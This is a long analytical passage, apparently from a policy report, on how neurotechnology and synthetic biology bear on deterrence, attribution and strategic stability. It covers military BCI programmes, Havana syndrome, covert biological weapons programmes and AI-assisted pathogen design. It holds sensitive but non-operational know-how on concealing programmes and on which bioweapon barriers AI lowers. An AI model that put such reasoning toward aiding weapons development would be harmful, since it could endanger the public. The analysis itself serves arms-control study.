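A person typing 40 words a minute on a keyboard produces about 200 characters a minute. If each character is one of 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and a space), it carries 4.75 bits, so the typist produces about 950 bits a minute, or 35 times as much as the BCI. Real text is more predictable, so the true figure is lower, but the gap remains large.

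Implants have closed much of the gap, helped by AI that decodes the signals. In 2025 the American research consortium BrainGate described a paralysed volunteer who typed about 110 characters a minute by attempting to move their fingers. On the same rough measure, that is about 520 bits a minute. UNIDIR cites two speech studies from 2025 as examples of decoding with non-invasive devices, but both used surgically implanted electrodes. One produced speech at about 47 words a minute, roughly a third as fast as ordinary conversation. These are remarkable results for people who cannot move or speak, but a soldier who can do both would still be faster using fingers or voice.

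The bit rate also doesn't show how many wrong commands a user sends, which matters for weapons. A user making 40 selections a minute at 70 per cent accuracy transmits about 26 bits a minute, nearly as much as one making 20 selections at 90 per cent, but sends twelve wrong commands a minute instead of two. The user may not be able to undo a mistaken missile launch as they could delete an error in a letter.

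### Military programmes

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, has explored links between brains and machines since the 1970s. Its best-known effort to create such links without surgery is the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3). DARPA announced six teams for the programme in May 2019. It wanted a portable device that able-bodied service members could use to control drones or defend computer networks. The device had to both read from and write to the brain, through 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, within 50 milliseconds. An EEG electrode, by contrast, picks up activity from several square centimetres of the brain's surface.

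The N3 teams tried several combinations of methods. One paired sensitive magnetic detectors with ultrasound, while another used light to detect the tiny movements that tissue makes when its neurons fire. Two proposed getting particles or genetic material into the brain without surgery, so "wearable" describes their systems only loosely. Published results include magnetic control of genetically modified fruit flies. No team has publicly demonstrated a complete headset that meets the target in people.

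An older DARPA project produced a more practical result. A camera and software searched a landscape for threats and flashed images of possible targets to a person wearing an EEG cap, which recorded the brain's response when the person recognised a threat. In tests that DARPA reported in 2012, adding the person and the cap cut false alarms from 810 an hour to five. Much of that improvement may have come from the person, who could perhaps have rejected most of the false alarms without the cap, by pressing a button.

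Chinese military work is harder to document. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that military research institutions in the United States and China have benefited from national brain research programmes (the BRAIN Initiative and the China Brain Project), but they describe no Chinese device in service. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing "purported brain-control weaponry", but it published no evidence that such a weapon worked. The British Ministry of Defence published a study of human augmentation in 2021, and the French defence company Thales has a research lead for BCIs, but these are signs of interest rather than evidence of a fielded system.

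### Whether stimulation improves performance

Armed forces hope stimulation could make healthy people more alert or help them learn languages and marksmanship faster. Some experiments have reported large gains, but many involved few people, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Analyses that pool many experiments give a better estimate. They usually report an effect size, which is the average difference between stimulated and unstimulated people divided by the normal spread of scores (the standard deviation).

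In studies of weak direct current in healthy people, pooled effect sizes for memory and reaction time mostly lie between zero and about 0.3. Horvath and colleagues concluded in 2015 that a single session had no reliable effect on cognition, although critics objected to how they had selected and combined the studies. In 2023, Grover and colleagues pooled about a hundred studies of alternating current and found modest improvements.

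An effect size of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If reaction times in a unit have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the gain is 10 milliseconds, and a good night's sleep might produce a larger one. An army that trains thousands of people might still find such a gain worthwhile if it carries over from a computer task to real work, but it would be much too small to change the military balance.

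### Faster operators and uncrewed systems

Mantellassi and Madziwa consider the control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable and most disruptive military uses of BCIs. UNIDIR reports that a commercial wearable can already pilot a drone or a four-legged robot. Piloting a drone this way requires little of the BCI, because the drone's own software can keep it level and on course while the user sends a few simple commands, which four buttons could also send. UNIDIR also describes active BCIs, which the user controls deliberately, as slow, noisy and inaccurate.

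Nobody can steer a hundred drones individually by any method, so software has to do most of the flying while the operator chooses objectives. The operator then spends most of their time on judgement. This limits the time saved by a BCI, which supporters argue would let one person direct a whole swarm. If it takes ten seconds to assess a target and half a second to press a button, eliminating the button press saves less than 5 per cent of the time.

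A faster drone pilot could help win a battle, but would affect strategic stability only by threatening nuclear forces or shortening a leader's time to decide. Cutting half a second from each of 20 steps in the warning process would save only 10 seconds of a missile's 30-minute flight.

Passive BCIs, which monitor states such as fatigue without deliberate commands, have better prospects. One that alerted a supervisor when a missile-warning officer was nearly asleep could slightly reduce the risk of a mistake, which would be stabilising. UNIDIR expects the first realistic military uses to be in medical rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and expects that special forces will probably be the first to use the devices in operations.

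### Human control of weapons

A BCI could also weaken human control. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that close integration may make it hard to tell machine input from human judgement, and that faster exchange leaves less time to think. In an extreme case, operators might mistake a machine's input for their own thoughts. UNIDIR adds that a BCI may be unable to distinguish an intention to act from a passing thought, and that an emergency shutdown of an implant could injure its user.

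Such confusion would be very dangerous in nuclear warning, because an officer who cannot tell the software's judgement from their own provides no independent check. But the extreme case requires a device that can write complex information into a healthy brain, and none exists. Current stimulation can make people see flashes of light or feel a touch, which is very different from making them believe that missiles are coming. Designers can also require a separate physical action before a weapon fires.

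Automation bias already causes a similar problem with ordinary screens, so neurotechnology would at most make an existing weakness worse. It might even help. UNIDIR also reports the argument that operators who could take in more data would have more meaningful control. The legal problems are more specific to neurotechnology. Captors might be unable to tell whether a wounded soldier with an implant could still call in a strike, so they might treat every such soldier as a permanent threat.

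### Reading and influencing leaders

UNIDIR recommends treating neural data as a strategic asset because it can reveal a person's stress threshold, decision-making patterns and susceptibility to influence. An adversary that knew a commander tended to give way under pressure might push harder in a crisis. It could get the data by hacking a military headset or by buying it from a company that claims the right to resell its customers' recordings.

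But a recording of a general's attention during training does not show what that general would advise after a nuclear strike. Researchers have no recordings of people making that decision, so they cannot test whether a model predicts it. Intelligence services also have easier sources. Anomaly 6, an American phone-tracking firm, boasts that it can pinpoint CIA and National Security Agency officials (Biddle, 2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate*). The greater danger may be false confidence, since people tend to assume that neural data is accurate. A government that wrongly believed it had measured a rival leader's resolve might take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

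UNIDIR makes a much larger claim, that neurotechnology matters strategically mainly because it could shape the will of populations, policymakers or the state itself. This claim depends partly on UNIDIR's broad definition of neurotechnology as applied neuroscience in general. The definition includes "cognitive warfare", the use of knowledge about human biases to manipulate people, even when no device is involved. Propaganda can affect a crisis, but governments used it long before anyone could record brain activity, so its successes are poor evidence for the power of neurotechnology.

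Present devices can influence the brain directly only with physical access to the person. A magnetic coil works only within a few centimetres of its target, and scalp electrodes have to touch the head. Mantellassi and Madziwa mention laboratory techniques for strengthening or erasing selected memories, but call remote control of soldiers one of the more speculative applications. They also avoid the term "brain hacking", partly because an attacker who breaks into a BCI has hacked a connected device rather than the brain.

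An attacker could target a leader through a medical implant. In 2007, doctors disabled the wireless function of US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart defibrillator for fear that someone could use it to assassinate him. Doctors could take the same simple precaution with many brain implants.

### Neuroactive agents

Neuroactive agents are chemicals that can act on the nervous system without any device. Nerve agents such as sarin block an enzyme that normally switches off nerve signals to the muscles, and the victim stops breathing. Other agents are meant to leave people asleep, confused or unable to act. Both sides in the Cold War studied drugs that alter perception and behaviour, and the US Army stockpiled one, BZ, which can cause days of delirium.

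An attacker might hope to put a missile crew or a cabinet out of action without killing anyone, and so avoid retaliation. The main difficulty is controlling the dose, because people in the same building inhale different amounts, and a dose that puts one person to sleep can stop another from breathing. In October 2002 Russian security forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the gas. An attacker outside a rival's command post would have less control over the dose and little chance of treating the victims.

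The attacker would also have to incapacitate everyone who could order retaliation at roughly the same time. Even with a high chance of success against each person, the attack would often leave at least one able to act, as would an attack on several independent launch links. Neuroactive agents are therefore more useful for an assassination or a raid than for disarming a nuclear state.

Better knowledge of the brain might produce more selective agents, but it would do less to solve the problem of delivering them evenly. Mantellassi and Madziwa call the threat from weapons that degrade thinking speculative and open to debate, though they note that experts expect states and other groups to become better able to develop such drugs or devices. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a decision on police use of aerosolised agents.

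### Anomalous health incidents

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo and extreme headaches. Canadian diplomats there reported similar symptoms in early 2017, and American officials later reported cases in other countries. Blick's *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains* puts the total at more than 1,000 cases. The US government calls them anomalous health incidents, but they are commonly known as Havana syndrome. One theory, which Russia denies, is that Russia attacked the victims with a directed-energy weapon, a device that aims concentrated radiation at a target.

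Official assessments have mostly doubted that a foreign state was responsible for Havana syndrome. The New York Times' *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026) describes the FBI's early view. Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* reports problems with the Canadian assessment. Gabbard later rescinded the two main American assessments (Lillis, 2026, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*).

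| Date | Government body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FBI (internal report) | Possibly "social contagion" |
| March 2023 | US intelligence community | Very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible |
| 2024 | Global Affairs Canada | No malicious act by a foreign actor |
| January 2025 | US intelligence community | Foreign role very unlikely, though an official said analysts could not rule it out in a few cases |
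| June 2026 | US Director of National Intelligence | Withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments |

The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the assessments shortly before she was due to leave office. Her office said the assessments had excluded relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. The heads of several agencies had already agreed at a congressional hearing that the 2025 assessment should be withdrawn, although the CIA director deferred to Gabbard. These may be good reasons to discard the assessments, but they are not evidence that an attack took place. Lillis also reports that William Burns, the previous CIA director, took office expecting to find Russia responsible and gradually changed his mind as analysts found no definitive evidence.

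A new book by the journalists Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados blames Russia, and The New York Times calls it the strongest case yet for deliberate attacks. The book cites brain scans that appear to show signs of head trauma, but a scan cannot show who caused an injury. Blick repeats a report by the journalist Catherine Herridge that a military hospital near Washington has treated at least six suspected new cases since the summer. The hospital had not answered her questions. A government task force is also investigating, and has brought in Anomaly 6, presumably to find out whose phones were near the victims.

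A few attacks would be hard to detect because headaches and dizziness are so common. If 1 per cent of a government's 100,000 staff developed unexplained symptoms over several years, there would be 1,000 cases. If someone attacked ten other staff, those attacks would make up only about 1 per cent of all cases and barely change the overall pattern. Investigators could then find no sign of a campaign and still be unable to rule out a few attacks, which is close to the position US analysts took in January 2025.

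If Russia did attack these officials, it has gone largely unpunished for a decade, which is unsurprising when attribution is so weak. The suspicion did harm even if Russia was not responsible. In 2019 Canada announced that it would withdraw up to half of its embassy staff from Havana, and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee has accused American intelligence officials of a cover-up. The affair has not caused a military crisis, but similar illnesses could be more dangerous if they affected several warning officers or ministers during a confrontation, because their government might have only hours to decide whether an attack had begun. Even a natural illness could then make the government think war was more likely.

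### An enhancement race driven by suspicion

A state might also invest in neurotechnology because it suspects that others are ahead. Mantellassi and Madziwa call this a potential "enhancement race" and warn that governments could abandon ethical and legal safeguards to keep up. UNIDIR also fears a division between armed forces that have cognitive enhancement and those that do not. This route to strategic effect depends least on whether the technology works, because even a failed project can alarm a rival if it is secret.

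A race in headsets would still matter less to nuclear deterrence than a race in missiles. A submarine crew with ordinary reaction times can retaliate just as well as an enhanced one, so a state that falls behind in enhancement does not lose its second-strike capability. The more immediate harm would be to soldiers, who may find it hard to refuse an unproven device when a superior offers it. There is little public evidence that a race has begun. Laboratory research and export restrictions show that governments are interested and wary, but not that they are rushing to equip their forces.

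Both UNIDIR publications rest mainly on expert opinion. Mantellassi and Madziwa set out possible risks and leave an in-depth assessment for later, while the conference report summarises what its speakers said. Neither gives an example of neurotechnology changing a state's decision to strike or to arm. UNIDIR also warns against basing rules on an exaggerated sense of harm, and that warning applies to its claim about shaping the will of a state.

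Warnings about neurotechnology support some inexpensive precautions, such as encrypting neural signals and planning for manufacturers to stop maintaining their devices. Civilian rules, including UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, do not cover military use. UNIDIR suggests states could voluntarily report neurotechnology research with potential military significance. Such reports would be hard to verify, but governments may be more willing to make them now, while they have few capabilities worth hiding.

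## Synthetic biology: biological weapons, attribution and deterrence

A biological weapon consists of a pathogen or toxin and a system for spreading it. Synthetic biology mainly affects the first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both parts, and every nuclear-armed state except Israel has joined it. Cross and Carus, two specialists in the history of these weapons, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900 in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale in war, against China during the Second World War.

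### What becomes easier and what stays hard

A weapons programme once had to find its pathogen in nature or get it from another laboratory. That constraint is weaker now that companies make DNA to order, although many screen their customers and the United States has recently imposed new rules on such orders. Genetic engineering lets scientists change an organism deliberately instead of searching for a useful natural variant, and AI design tools may extend what they can do. Automated equipment, much of it identical to what vaccine makers use, reduces the staff and space that production needs. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that such advances are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes once had.

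States gain less from synthetic biology than small groups do, because governments could always obtain pathogens and hire microbiologists. The bigger change for states may be that they can now hide a weapons programme in a smaller building.

Other steps remain difficult. A computer can't reliably predict how an altered organism will behave outside the laboratory, so a programme still needs physical tests, and large tests are hard to hide. Delivery depends on the weather and on specialised engineering. Cross and Carus know of only two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, that learned to spread agents on a large scale. A contagious disease also spreads across borders and may return to the country that released it. An attacker could vaccinate its own population first, but vaccinating millions of people against a disease that nobody has would attract attention.

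### The Soviet programme under the ban

The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then violated it on a large scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but did much of the secret weapons work. The whole programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible until they could investigate in the city in 1992.

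American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of its extent, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. According to Cross and Carus, a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called the underestimate the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Such a programme would, if anything, be easier to hide today because it could be smaller.

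The Soviet Union's reasons for continuing are less clear. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing too, even though President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. This would be a clear case of the security dilemma. Cross and Carus give more weight to domestic politics and bureaucracy, alongside perceived threats. The explanations are compatible, since an organisation with tens of thousands of jobs to protect has an incentive to believe that its rival is still developing weapons.

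Whatever the motive, the secret arsenal did little to deter anyone, because the United States didn't know how large it was, but it left lasting suspicion. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to military laboratories. Layne (2001) warned in *Firepower in the Lab* that Moscow had very little control over the loss of cultures and experts to other countries.

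### A secret weapon as a deterrent

People often call biological weapons the poor man's nuclear bomb. A state that can't afford nuclear weapons, or fears an attack before it can finish building them, might hope that biological weapons would protect it more cheaply. But a weapon deters only rivals that know about it, and a state that announces a biological weapon admits breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Cross and Carus conclude that biological weapons are ineffective as a strategic deterrent. They add that outsiders can't measure such an arsenal, because large programmes mostly kept few weapons in stock and relied on factories that could fill them when needed.

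A state could hint that it has biological weapons without admitting it, as Israel does with nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a rival would have to guess whether a secret pathogen could survive delivery and infect anyone, while nobody doubts that a nuclear bomb would work. In 1991 the American-led coalition suspected that Iraq had biological weapons, vaccinated many of its troops and attacked anyway. Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

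Coercion has similar problems. The threatening state has to prove that it has the weapon, which also helps the victim identify it. If the disease is contagious, the state can't recall it after release, and the victim may doubt that giving in would bring safety.

Smaller covert attacks are more plausible. Cross and Carus list assassination, sabotage, and damage to crops or livestock as ways to weaken a rival short of war. Losing a harvest would be serious, but it would threaten a large state's survival much less than a nuclear strike would. By the earlier calculation about coercion, it would therefore lower the threshold for striking first only slightly.

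### Defensive research that looks offensive

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory that develops a vaccine has to keep the pathogen, and may want to make an altered strain to test whether the vaccine would stop it. A foreign intelligence service that learns of such work can't easily tell whether it is meant for defence or attack.

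American defensive research has also been hard to distinguish from weapons development. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any pathogen, to understand the threat. American officials considered the project defensive, but they would probably have judged it differently if a Russian laboratory had built a model of an American bomblet.

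Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military work look alike and share the same institutions, so inspectors would need very intrusive access and might still miss a violation. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI could check laboratory records and flag inconsistencies in what states report under the convention. They say that proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the convention are largely untested. Better records would make it harder to lose or divert material, but they would reveal little about a government's intentions.

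The main public source of accusations is the State Department's annual arms control compliance report (2025), whose April 2025 edition has sections on four countries. The table combines Cross and Carus's summary with details from Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025).

| State | US allegation in April 2025 | The state's position |
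|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Denies it |
| North Korea | Has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme | Denies having biological weapons |
| Iran | Keeps the intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Denies it and says it complies with the convention |
| China | Conducts military research on biology and toxins with possible weapons uses, helped by AI, and has not fully disclosed past work | Says it complies and has never had biological weapons |

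A US report that Arms Control Today covered in 2005 already accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. When the 2021 edition appeared, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed the whole report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes, because most of the underlying intelligence is secret. American intelligence has erred in both directions. It missed most of the Soviet programme, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq it described mobile Iraqi weapons laboratories that turned out not to exist. Russia makes its own accusations, chiefly that the United States ran military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. In November 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted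 for the proposal.

### Disease among forces and leaders

An attacker might try to weaken a rival's second-strike capability by infecting its missile crews or cabinet members. The COVID-19 pandemic gives some idea of the effect. In spring 2020 the virus infected about a quarter of the crew of the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, which spent roughly two months at Guam. Britain's prime minister went into intensive care that April, and the American president entered hospital in October. No rival attacked during these periods, and the nuclear forces of both countries kept operating.

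Disease is poorly suited to a disarming strike. People fall ill at different times, often days after exposure, and a government whose missile crews are getting sick still has working missiles and can call in replacement crews. A submarine that left port before the outbreak has a healthy crew. To exploit the illness, the attacker would have to strike during a short period that it couldn't predict, against a government that was already alarmed.

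During a confrontation, even a natural outbreak could make a government fear an attack, as with the unexplained illnesses among diplomats. The government might then disperse its missiles, and its rival would see the dispersal but not the reason for it.

### When the threat of punishment works

Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, describe deterrence through attribution as the main American policy tool against biological weapons. The earlier example of an attacker who might go unidentified follows a general rule. If an attack is worth G to the attacker, the victim's punishment would cost it P, and the probability of attribution is a, the threat deters when:

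a × P > G

With P at 100 and G at 30, a must exceed 0.3 for deterrence to work. The relevant value of a is the attacker's own estimate, so a victim's excellent forensic laboratories add nothing to deterrence if the attacker thinks they are poor.

The formula assumes that the victim always punishes an attacker it has identified. If it did so only half the time, the expected punishment would fall to 50 and a would have to exceed 0.6. Vaccines, stockpiled medicines and good hospitals lower the required value of a by reducing the attacker's gain, G. This is the idea behind what Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call deterrence by resilience. If these measures halved G, a would have to exceed only 0.15.

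| Situation | G | Expected punishment if identified | Attribution must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Victim punishes only half the time | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Medical defences halve the gain | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Small covert attack with mild punishment | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |

Small attacks can therefore be harder to deter than large ones, as the last row shows. No government would go to war over one poisoned dissident, and if the likely punishment is a few expelled diplomats, an attacker may accept even a 50% chance of being caught. The record fits this pattern better than it fits the fear of a secret plague. Cross and Carus see Russia's use of poison in assassinations as a sign that some leaders value deniable attacks.

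### Tracing an attack

Investigators first have to establish whether an attack took place. Doctors and epidemiologists map who fell ill, where and when, and look for a pattern that a natural outbreak wouldn't produce. Microbiologists then sequence the pathogen's genome and compare it with known strains. The number of differences between two strains gives a rough date for their common ancestor. If each lineage gains about two mutations a month, 12 differences suggest that they separated about three months ago. The physical and chemical properties of any recovered material may also point to a particular laboratory. Scientists call this work microbial forensics, a field that the National Academies trace largely to the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters.

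The 2001 anthrax attacks show how slow attribution can be, even with physical evidence and a domestic culprit. Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to American journalists and senators, killed five people. The FBI investigated from late 2001 until February 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, was responsible. By then he had killed himself. The case against him rested on a combination of factors, including motive, opportunity and his access to the source of the spores (War on the Rocks, 2019). A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

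The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) describes two other difficult cases, COVID-19 and the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British cattle. In 2007 investigators traced the virus to a site shared by a government institute and a vaccine company, but could not determine which had released it, despite full access to both. Investigators of a foreign attack would probably have no access to the suspected laboratory and no samples of its strains to compare with the one used in the attack.

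Genetic engineering can leave clues to its origin because laboratories have habitual ways of assembling DNA. In a public competition in 2020, the best programs identified the laboratory behind an engineered sequence about four times out of five. But the laboratories had openly deposited their work in a shared collection and were not trying to hide. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens. If the claim is correct, the model would help investigators decide whether an outbreak was deliberate, but they would still have to find out who was responsible.

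Institutions for attribution are also weak. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics*, George (2023) told Congress that the United States had neither a plan nor the apparatus for establishing how biological events begin. George directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former American officials and politicians. Warmbrod (2025), in *Advancing Thinking on Evidence for Biological Event Investigations*, likewise found that attribution was underdeveloped and lacked an agreed conceptual framework. The commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) lists microbial forensics and attribution among the AI-enabled work it recommends the United States fund.

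The commission has also published *Seeking the Source*, on biological attribution. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the commission found that attribution had improved since 2001 but that the United States was "still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack". The commission thinks AI could help design agents that evade existing attribution methods, but could also help investigators keep up. It has an interest in more biodefence spending, but its main finding agrees with the record of past investigations.

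Fear of defectors and intercepted messages may deter an attacker more than fear of genetic tracing, because a state can test whether its pathogen resembles a known strain but can't be sure that nobody in the programme will talk.

### Blaming the wrong state

A government under pressure to respond may not wait for good evidence. In October 2001, news reports linked the powder in the anthrax letters to Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

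Suppose that three states are equally likely to have caused an outbreak, and that investigators find a clue that is four times as likely to appear if State A is guilty as it is if either of the others is. The probability that A is guilty rises from 33 to 67 per cent (4 ÷ 6). Many politicians would treat that as proof and punish A, which would be innocent one time in three. For the probability to reach 95 per cent, the clue would have to be 38 times as likely if A is guilty. An attacker could make even that figure meaningless by planting the clue.

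Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back. If a is 0.5, an attack brings an expected punishment of 50. But suppose the state also faces a 25 per cent chance of the same punishment if it does nothing, because its rival tends to blame it for natural outbreaks. Attacking then adds only 25 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 30. To deter the attack, a would have to exceed 0.55. A government that lowers its standard of proof to look tough can therefore make an attack more attractive.

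One proposed remedy is an investigation that other countries trust. In a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane propose combining better attribution with greater transparency and clearer accountability, to change a state's calculation before it starts a programme. Of the three, transparency is the hardest to obtain from the states that cause most concern.

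### Nuclear retaliation

The policies of several nuclear-armed states allow a nuclear response to a biological attack. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but in January 2003 it said that after a major biological or chemical attack it would "retain the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons". Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to the use of any weapon of mass destruction against Russia or its allies.

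US nuclear posture reviews have kept open the option of a nuclear response to a biological attack. In the 2010 review, the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, but reserved the right to adjust that promise as the biological threat evolved. The 2018 review said that the United States might consider nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". In 2022 the Biden administration gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

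India has not publicly replaced its 2003 statement. American policy is less certain, because a president can change it without publishing anything. There is no sign that the second Trump administration has ruled out a nuclear response to biological attack, and the 2022 wording resembles that of Trump's earlier review. A rival should probably assume that the option remains.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond nuclear deterrence* argues that this vagueness makes nuclear war more likely. Nuclear deterrence has relied on clear attribution and signals, and biological attacks may offer neither. If a government makes a nuclear threat that it would probably never carry out, its other nuclear threats may also become less credible. The attribution condition supports part of this argument. Suppose nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the attacker, who believes an identified attack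 has only a 2 per cent chance of provoking it. Even if attribution were certain, the expected loss would be 20, too little to deter an attack worth 30 to the attacker. A conventional response that inflicts a loss of 100, with an 80 per cent chance of being carried out, deters the same attack once the probability of attribution, a, exceeds 0.375.

Defenders of ambiguity reply that a leader contemplating mass murder may not weigh a 2 per cent chance of annihilation so precisely. They often cite the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States threatened Iraq with severe but unspecified consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had both and used neither against the coalition. Some Iraqi officials later said they had feared a nuclear reply, though James Baker, the American secretary of state, wrote that President Bush had already decided against one. Ambiguity may have deterred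 Iraq, but Iraq also knew that the coalition could march on Baghdad, and the coalition could easily have identified Iraq as the attacker.

Because disease acts slowly, a government facing an epidemic can usually investigate for weeks without losing its ability to retaliate, whereas a leader who receives a missile warning has only minutes. The exception is a government that believes the epidemic is meant to disable its nuclear forces. Secure nuclear forces therefore reduce the danger of a rash nuclear response to disease, as they do with a false missile warning.

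### Whether new science will start an arms race

According to one argument, new science could start a biological arms race by making the weapons cheaper and more effective, which leads some state to take an interest in them. Its rivals can't tell its defensive work from offensive work, so they assume it is offensive and start programmes of their own. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, accept some of the premises. They note that a state can conceal weapons development inside legitimate science, and that the effects of an attack may be delayed or ambiguous.

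Cross and Carus think a biological arms race is highly unlikely. They argue mainly that states have avoided biological weapons because the weapons have little military use, and that recent science has not changed this. Governments readily agreed to ban the weapons because they didn't want them. The number of suspected programmes has fallen from a peak of ten in the late 1970s to two, or four if Iran and China are included, even though biology has advanced enormously. Past programmes often began because an influential scientist promoted them, and a military purpose was sought afterwards. They add that COVID-19 showed leaders how uncontrollable a pandemic would be.

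Their low count is weak evidence of a decline if, as they also argue, intelligence services are largely incapable of detecting small covert programmes. If intelligence finds only half of them, four suspects imply about eight in all, not far below the old peak. The figure for the 1970s also draws on decades of evidence from defectors and opened archives, which the present figure lacks. On the other hand, some of the current accusations may be false.

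Another of their tests is also weak. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of having biological weapons, and no country has visibly armed in response. But the accused governments know what their own laboratories are doing, and most other governments didn't believe Russia. A security dilemma arises only when a rival is truly afraid, as Alibek said his colleagues were.

The argument about military usefulness is stronger, because it doesn't depend on finding hidden programmes. Testing, delivery and control of spread have limited these weapons for a century, and synthetic biology has helped least with those steps. Progress on any of them, such as a reliable way to confine a disease to chosen victims, would be a better warning sign than cheaper DNA. Political restraint could also weaken. Cross and Carus judge that the norms against biological weapons remain intact, while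 Albertson (2026) warns in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that agreements on chemical and biological weapons will be the next to disappear unless the arms control community changes course.

A Cold War-style arms race is therefore improbable, because neither side could count the other's weapons and build more in response. States could more easily drift into hedging, in which each expands its defensive research and keeps the means to turn it quickly into weapons. Most of that activity would be legal, and much of it would protect people from natural disease, so a government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to open its laboratories to them before they asked.

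## What changes when the technologies are combined

Convergence is the combination of two or more technologies so that one changes what another can do. For example, AI that writes a working genome lets biologists make something they could not have designed unaided. An army's owning both drones and vaccines is not convergence, because neither changes what the other can do.

Specialists in weapons proliferation mostly expect convergence to make weapons easier to get. SIPRI warns that advances in biology, combined with AI, robotics and 3D printing, have increased the possibilities for developing and using biological weapons. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025) covers AI, 3D printing, synthetic biology and quantum technology, but not neurotechnology. Vestergaard thinks that AI combined with automated laboratories, drones and miniature equipment considerably lowers the barriers for hostile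 groups, though it could also help inspectors analyse what states declare. How much easier a weapon becomes to get depends on which barrier is highest.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a project has four independent steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is the product of the four, 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent. If an AI tool raises the second step's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the project becomes five times as likely to succeed, but its chance is still only 0.25 per cent because the weakest step hasn't changed. Even if the first three steps were certain to succeed, the project would fail 95 times in 100 because the fourth step would still have a 0.05 chance of success.

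Two technologies that improve different steps of a process multiply each other's effect, even when neither changes how the other works. If laboratory robots also raised the third step's probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall chance of success would be 1 per cent, twenty times the original. Adding the two separate gains would give only 0.4 per cent.

The model can also be badly wrong, often by understating the risk, because people who succeed at one step tend to succeed at the next. Suppose one person in ten is skilled and completes each of three steps 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each step is 18 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.6 per cent. The actual rate of completing all three steps is 7.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the skilled tenth.

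People can also try again. The table shows what happens to the original four-step project if its owner can attempt each step ten times.

| | Without the AI tool | With the AI tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
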